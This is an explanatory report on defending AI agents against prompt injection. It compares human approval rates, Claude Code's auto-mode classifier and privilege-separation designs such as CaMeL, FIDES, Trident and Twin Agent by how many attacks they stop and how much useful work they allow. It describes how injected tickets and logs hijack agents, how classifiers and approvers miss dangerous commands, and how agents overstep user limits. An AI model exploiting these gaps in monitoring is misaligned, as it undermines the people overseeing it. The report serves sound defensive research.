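When the dental company's assistant asks to restore an old version of the software, an engineer reads the request and the reason for it, then approves or rejects it. Several designs leave their hardest cases to this decision. Meta's rule allows a session all three properties if someone supervises it, Flowsh holds back risky changes until the user decides, and OpenAI wants approval for production changes above a fixed limit. Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with an approver who never made a mistake, but real approvers do. A company can let one agent read tickets and repair servers if its approvers catch nearly every harmful request. If they catch few, the company has to withhold a capability or contain the agent instead.

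### What approval should add

An approver reviews the agent's chosen action before it happens, so they can block it regardless of which ticket or web page misled the agent. This is most valuable for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a clinic's appointments. The approving engineer may also know that the old version has a security flaw, and can call the clinic to ask whether it really reported a fault. The log also records who was responsible for the decision.

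*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 65 percent wanted the agent to consult them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 63 percent already required approval or a warning before risky actions.

Who approves also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reviewers who have the expertise to judge the agent's work and don't benefit from approving it. A team of six will struggle to meet the second condition, because whoever reviews a repair at 3 a.m. probably wants to approve it quickly and go back to sleep.

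An approver's responsibility means little if they can't tell what they are approving. In the IBM team's test, for example, the project owner couldn't see the instructions hidden in an issue.

### How often reviewers catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the share was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate alone proves little, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read some of its requests. But most of their reasons for rejecting plans have nothing to do with security.

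Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

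Fatigue could explain why the share of dangerous commands caught fell from 17 to 5 percent, but even the freshest testers let through about five in six. Sending people fewer requests would not be enough. The testers had nothing at stake, which probably made them less careful than an engineer looking after live servers. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval. Still, engineers who caught four times as many dangerous commands would miss nearly half of them.

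People did much better in a different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of these. They read plain descriptions instead of commands. They also should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had more reason to stay alert than a developer whose prompts are nearly all harmless.

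In Yan's second group, a model approved the safest actions and left only ten for people to review, including all seven bad ones. People blocked 53.9 percent of the bad actions, so fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably more careful. A third group wrote rules in advance, but mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time, and then approved two-thirds of the bad actions it asked about. All three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how many bad actions an approver catches.

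### Why a careful engineer may still say yes

A permission prompt usually shows the command but not its effects. A short command can start a script that does almost anything, and a long one may be impossible to read in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 user reports partly to failures of review. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision.

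A person who reads a command carefully before approving it may still miss some of its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code and a database update that also deleted three tables, both run with exactly the commands the user had asked for. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a report of what changed. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record. The approver in these tests was automated, but a person could read a report of that length.

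The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for such a report because a hostile ticket may have influenced it. An engineer who checks only whether the explanation makes sense may approve a harmful change.

Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, and the difference from other developers was not statistically significant. These habits are self-reported, but few developers would be likely to exaggerate their carelessness.

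*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and concludes that a system that requests approval more often can be less safe. This result comes from a calculation rather than a study of people, but it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

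### Handing the decision to a second model

Software can approve commands in place of a person, for example by blocking those that match forbidden patterns. The security company Adversa AI found such filters unreliable in 10 of the 11 open-source agents it examined, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

Claude Code's auto mode, released in March 2026, uses a language model to approve actions. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions.

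Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, on the reasoning that developers can review such edits later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which makes a quick judgement and reasons at more length only if that judgement is to block. A blocked agent can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

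The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds from it the tool results, where injected text usually arrives, and the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A separate check scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, so a person who clicked through prompts added almost nothing to the classifier in this test.

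Other tests gave very different results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 operations tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a stale job when similar jobs belonged to the user's colleagues. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues later ran the same tasks on a newer version of Claude Code and on two other products.

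| Test of auto mode | Source | Harmful or unauthorised actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | Anthropic | 7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | Anthropic | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped | Anthropic | 17% |
| Vague operations tasks, newer version | Yang and colleagues | 54% |
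| Vague operations tasks, first version | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

Anthropic also reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. The 17 percent comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81 percent with the 17 percent, because they built their tasks to be borderline.

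More than a third of the changes in the test were file edits that never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project's record of them instead. On an operations team, a file in the project folder may control a live server, so an unchecked edit can do as much damage as a command.

### What the approver doesn't know

Yang and colleagues traced most of the errors on vague tasks to unstated limits. Of 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. When the researchers added a sentence stating those limits, the share of these actions that the products allowed fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and the products also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no unauthorised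 actions.

Stating the limits therefore takes little effort and helps a great deal when the agent is honest. But the study didn't include attackers who adapted to the checker, so the improvement may not carry over to a hijacked agent.

Some limits are also hard to check without tool results. If an agent asks to cancel a job by its number, the number alone doesn't show whose job it is. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, checkers given the rules but not the tool results allowed 60 percent of unauthorised cancellations, and adding the results cut this to 4 percent. But Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier to protect it from injections. A checker could avoid this trade-off by looking up the job's owner in a record that outsiders can't write to.

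A human approver who made the original request knows the limits they forgot to mention, which is an advantage over a classifier if they read the approval prompt. But they also have the most interest in seeing the job finished.

### What critics and defenders accept

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. He was less convinced by the July test in which none of 720 injections succeeded, and wanted more independent confirmation. That test is also weak evidence for the classifier, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even without it. Willison doubted that auto mode could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to fetch a malicious package, and preferred to deny the agent access to harmful tools and data.

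Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's attack on auto mode, published on 26 August, worked in three of five runs against Opus 5. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the zero did not cover every kind of attack.

Anthropic defends auto mode by comparing it with what users actually do. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it advised users to review such changes themselves even when it made the mode a default. That advice is consistent with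 the 13.6 percent only if people review production changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

### A trial that would settle the question

To test whether human approval stops attacks, a company could plant harmful requests among the real ones that engineers receive about their own systems, with safeguards so that approving one did nothing. The planted requests would have to be rare, and some should come with a persuasive explanation like one a hostile ticket might produce. The researchers should compare a person, a classifier and both together, and show some approvers a report of the command's effects instead of the command itself. They should also count the harmless requests that each group refuses, because an approver who refuses everything would catch every attack.

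Such a trial would need about 430 planted harmful requests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 90 percent from one of 95 percent. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, each group would have to review about 430,000 requests. The dental company's six engineers, at 100 requests a day each, would take almost two years to review that many, but Anthropic or OpenAI could run the trial across many customers. Meta and OpenAI recommend requiring approval for a small number of sensitive actions, which would take longer to test because it produces so few requests. None of these studies measured how well engineers review those requests.

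## How much useful work separation costs

If approvers miss as many harmful requests as Anthropic's testers did, the dental company has a stronger reason to keep tickets and logs away from the model that controls its servers. But that model can't repair a fault reported in a ticket if it gets no information from the ticket. Before separating its assistant into parts, the company needs to know how much work the assistant would still do.

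Researchers measure useful work as utility, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes. AgentDojo has 97 such tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat settings. To measure the attack success rate, researchers run each task again with injections planted in the data the agent reads. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

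A defence needs to be tested on both how well it stops attacks and how much useful work the agent can still do. Cheng and Tsao published only attack results for their divided OpenClaw agent, so their attack score of zero doesn't show whether it still handled email well. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes gave credit to a design that couldn't read the necessary data, because the agent had guessed correctly or the right outcome was to do nothing.

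### The measured costs

The widest comparison comes from *Trident* (2026), which ran CaMeL, FIDES and its own new design, also called Trident, on the same models. Like FIDES, Trident gives its planner information from untrusted text through restricted answers. It also limits the total information in those answers and asks the user about calls that its policy for the task doesn't cover. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) compared CaMeL with its own design, which passes short hints between two agents.

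The AgentDojo figures below are for runs without an attack.

| Design | Model | Benchmark | Completed undefended | Completed with the design | Cost per run, against undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo | 82.5% | 42.3% | About 3 times |
| CaMeL | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AgentDojo | 86.6% | 46.4% | 1.4 times |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | 61.9% | 30.9% | Not given |
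| FIDES | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | About 82% | About 52% | Not given |
| FIDES | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo | 82.5% | 25.8% | About 2 times |
| FIDES | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AgentDojo | 86.6% | 38.1% | 1.9 times |
| Trident | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo | 82.5% | 68.0% | About 10 times |
| Trident | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AgentDojo | 86.6% | 79.4% | 2.7 times |
| Twin Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | 61.9% | 62.9% | Not given |
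| Twin Agent | GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench, with injections added | 61.2% | 62.5% | About 2 times |

The GPT-4.1 and Sonnet figures come from *Trident*, the Gemini and GPT-5.2 figures from Hu and colleagues, and the GPT-4o figures from Costa and colleagues. This report averages the GPT-4o figures across AgentDojo's four settings, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

On all three models, CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Both teams were testing CaMeL against their own designs. Hu and colleagues allowed it three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten, which they say lowered its score from about 35 percent to 30.9 percent.

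The two sets of FIDES results can't be compared, even though both use AgentDojo, because the teams used different models and software. It also isn't fair to compare Trident directly with the versions of CaMeL and FIDES in the table, because the testers granted all of Trident's approval requests, while CaMeL and FIDES ran with nobody to approve calls. When the testers also approved FIDES's blocked calls, FIDES completed 84.5 percent of tasks with Sonnet 4.5, more than Trident did.

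An undefended agent also completes fewer tasks under attack. On AgentDojo, injections cut undefended GPT-4.1's completion rate from 82.5 to 56.9 percent, while CaMeL completed 46.4 percent of attacked runs. Attacks thus narrowed the gap between them from 40 points to about 10. With Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 40 points and had no measurable benefit on AgentDojo, because the undefended model already resisted every attack.

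### Two jobs for the operations assistant

How much useful work separation prevents depends largely on whether an agent can plan its work before reading anything untrusted. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contain. Otherwise the task is data-dependent, and the agent has to learn something from the data before it can decide what to do.

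Suppose an engineer asks the dental company's assistant to summarise last night's error log, save the summary with the maintenance records and restart the booking server at 3 a.m. The planner can write every step before any model reads the log. A quarantined model then writes the summary, and ordinary code saves it and restarts the server. A hostile log entry could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't add a step or change which server restarts. Separation needs a little extra computing here, but the assistant can still do all three tasks.

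The next day, appointment reminders stop going out, and the engineer asks the assistant to find out why and fix it. The log includes text that patients typed into the booking form. An undefended agent chooses each step based on what it found in the previous one. It reads the log and sees that the text-message company is rejecting the reminder program's requests. It then checks the program's settings, finds that an access key expired on Sunday, and switches to the replacement key an engineer has already stored.

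CaMeL's planner could include steps for a full disk, a crashed program and an expired certificate, but the repair would fail if the cause were an expired access key and the plan didn't cover it. FIDES's planner could have a quarantined model choose from a list of causes, but that list could also omit the actual cause. If the planner read the log itself, a strict policy would block the repair.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a service crashes only in production. The agent can't tell which files to read, change or run until it has seen the production log. Xiang and colleagues argue that neither a fixed plan nor a fixed set of permissions can cover such work.

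AgentDojo contains few tasks like this. Of its 97 tasks, 20 are data-dependent by Costa and colleagues' definition, and Xiang and colleagues cite a count of only six that need a new plan or policy partway through. The benchmark therefore probably understates what separation would cost an operations agent. But the need to replan can't fully explain CaMeL's score of 42 percent, because it would have scored 79 percent if it had completed every data-independent task.

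Some of the remaining loss occurs because models misuse unfamiliar mechanisms. Costa and colleagues examined FIDES's failures and found that GPT-4o had confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that brought in untrusted data.

### When the plan depends on the text

*Trident* introduced ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which can't be fully planned without using untrusted text. Without an attack, undefended GPT-4.1 completed about 86 percent of the tasks, Trident completed 60.7 percent, and CaMeL completed 7.4 percent. FIDES completed 4.4 percent with nobody to approve its calls.

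CaMeL completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs, counting runs both with and without attacks. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the plan needed. The policies were written for AgentDojo, so policies written for these tasks might have blocked fewer calls. CaMeL cost 6.3 cents per run, or about 66 cents per completed task.

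Time per run can be a misleading measure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that an agent defended by Progent took 21 percent less time than an undefended one on their benchmark of data-dependent tasks. The defended agent was faster because it refused requests early, and it completed fewer than 30 percent of the tasks.

Attacks on ReplanInject succeeded in 68.1 percent of runs against undefended GPT-4.1, which completed only 20.2 percent of its tasks under attack. Trident completed 54.2 percent. At these rates, the company would get more work done with Trident only if more than about 43 percent of runs contained an attack. Few companies are attacked nearly that often, so the case for separation depends on the harm it prevents.

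### Twin Agent's short hints

A design can recover some of the useful work lost to separation by letting a little information across the boundary. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that fixes bugs reported by the public. If the agent can't learn anything from a report, it has to guess which of thousands of files contains the bug. The paper's design therefore lets a quarantined model read the report and send the agent restricted answers, such as the file, the line and the type of bug. The designer has to decide in advance which facts matter, and a form made for software bugs would have no field for an expired access key.

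Twin Agent allows free text but keeps it short. Its Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but can't take privileged actions. Its Safe Agent has the tools but can't see the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent checks what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send a hint about what to do next, so the hint only has to supply what is missing.

Hu and colleagues limited hints to 100 characters for software bugs and 200 for AgentDojo. A detector also checks each hint for signs of injection. In the missing-reminders case, the Explore Agent could report that the text-message company is rejecting the access key. The Safe Agent could then check the key's expiry date itself before changing anything.

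The researchers tested Twin Agent on 232 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, after adding malicious instructions to the bug reports. Undefended GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2 percent of the bugs and followed the malicious instructions 97 percent of the time. Twin Agent fixed 62.5 percent and never followed them. A version that allowed no messages between the agents fixed no bugs. The three-bug difference between Twin Agent and the undefended agent shows that the hints preserved the agent's usefulness, but is too small to show that they improved it. Twin Agent did reduce task completion in one AgentDojo setting, workplace chat, from 90.5 to 66.7 percent.

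The design relies on an attacker being unable to persuade a strong model in so few characters. To test this, the researchers used an automated search to find persuasive hints, then added text to the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to pass those hints on. In separate tests, the agent always passed them on. Over whole tasks, the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7 percent). When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded. An attack's success therefore seems to depend partly on chance, which is little protection if an attacker can submit another ticket.

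Longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack. Hu and colleagues give no formal guarantee. Cost kept them from testing an attack that adapts over several turns, so a stronger attack might do better. A hint of a hundred characters is also long enough to recommend an attacker's software package as the fix for a fault. In the bug-fixing tests, the Safe Agent could read the output of its own commands. On a server, that output might be a log full of text written by strangers, which the company would have to hide from the agent.

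### Can better models and policies close the gap?

Some evidence suggests that separation will prevent less useful work as models improve. FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model. *Trident* examined 48 of its design's failed runs and traced 45 to models making mistakes or stopping early. Only one failed because the planner needed text that the design had hidden. If that sample is typical, better models should recover much of the lost work.

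Better rules may also preserve useful work. On the AgentDyn benchmark, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini completed 46.7 percent of tasks undefended, 36.7 percent with ROPE, which chooses its rules to suit each request, and 15.0 percent with PFI, which replaces untrusted text with placeholders. ROPE's result shows how much useful work well-chosen rules can preserve, but it doesn't measure how much is lost to separation, because ROPE lets its agent read everything.

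CaMeL improved much less with a stronger model. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Sonnet 4.5 raised its score by about 4 points on AgentDojo and 1.5 points on ReplanInject.

FIDES improved far more, but only when someone could approve the calls it blocked. Using Sonnet 4.5, it completed 3.3 percent of attacked ReplanInject runs without approvals and 75.2 percent when testers approved every blocked call. In 90 percent of the runs with approvals, its planner read free text derived from untrusted data, and from then on the user's review was the only check.

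A mathematical result supports the view that strict separation and open-ended work conflict in principle. *Trident* proves that if untrusted text can pass no information to the planner, every version of that text leads to the same visible sequence of actions, assuming the same random choices and user decisions. An agent under that restriction, however capable its model, can't choose the right repair when the fault can be identified only from the log.

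Trident avoids the conflict by allowing a limited amount of information through. If the planner may learn *b* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^*b* sequences of actions. This limit is loose, because the typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers about untrusted text and 5 for reports of success or failure, and 24 bits allow nearly 17 million sequences. In these tests, the researchers had set the information limits too high to take effect, so Trident's safety came from hiding text, restricting actions and asking the user.

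How much of the lost work a company can recover therefore depends on how well it can describe acceptable repairs in advance. A policy can easily and safely allow switching to a stored key by requiring that the key come from the company's own store. A request to "do whatever the ticket says" is the hardest case, because no policy can always distinguish what the user meant from what an attacker added. Trident's attack success rate on such requests was 13.9 to 27.8 percent when the testers approved everything.

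Xiang and colleagues accept some of this risk. They would let a model judge whether a change of plan is reasonable, but only from a structured description of the change, never from the raw text. They give up a complete guarantee in return for a more useful agent, and aim to make attacks difficult.

### Testing on real repairs

None of these benchmarks measures the repair of production servers. A better test would replay several hundred past incidents on copies of the affected servers, with the original tickets and logs. Researchers could run the same current model without defenses and with each design, then compare how many faults it repaired, how much each repair cost and how often it needed an engineer's approval. They should report separately on faults that the designers had anticipated and faults they hadn't, because the overall average could be high even if the model repaired none of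 the unanticipated faults.

The attackers should try false but plausible facts as well as instructions. They should also know the design and be able to adjust throughout a repair. In *Trident*'s tests with GPT-4.1, standard attacks succeeded in 4.1 percent of runs when the testers approved every request, but the strongest attack written specifically for Trident succeeded in 10.0 percent. No attack succeeded when the researchers instead assumed a user who rejected every request showing the attacker's action, so the test should use real engineers as approvers.

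If separated agents repaired nearly as many unforeseen faults as undefended ones, without needing many more approvals, the loss of useful work would be mostly an engineering problem. If they kept failing on those faults as models improved, the dental company would have to leave such repairs to its engineers or accept that strangers can influence the agents' repairs.
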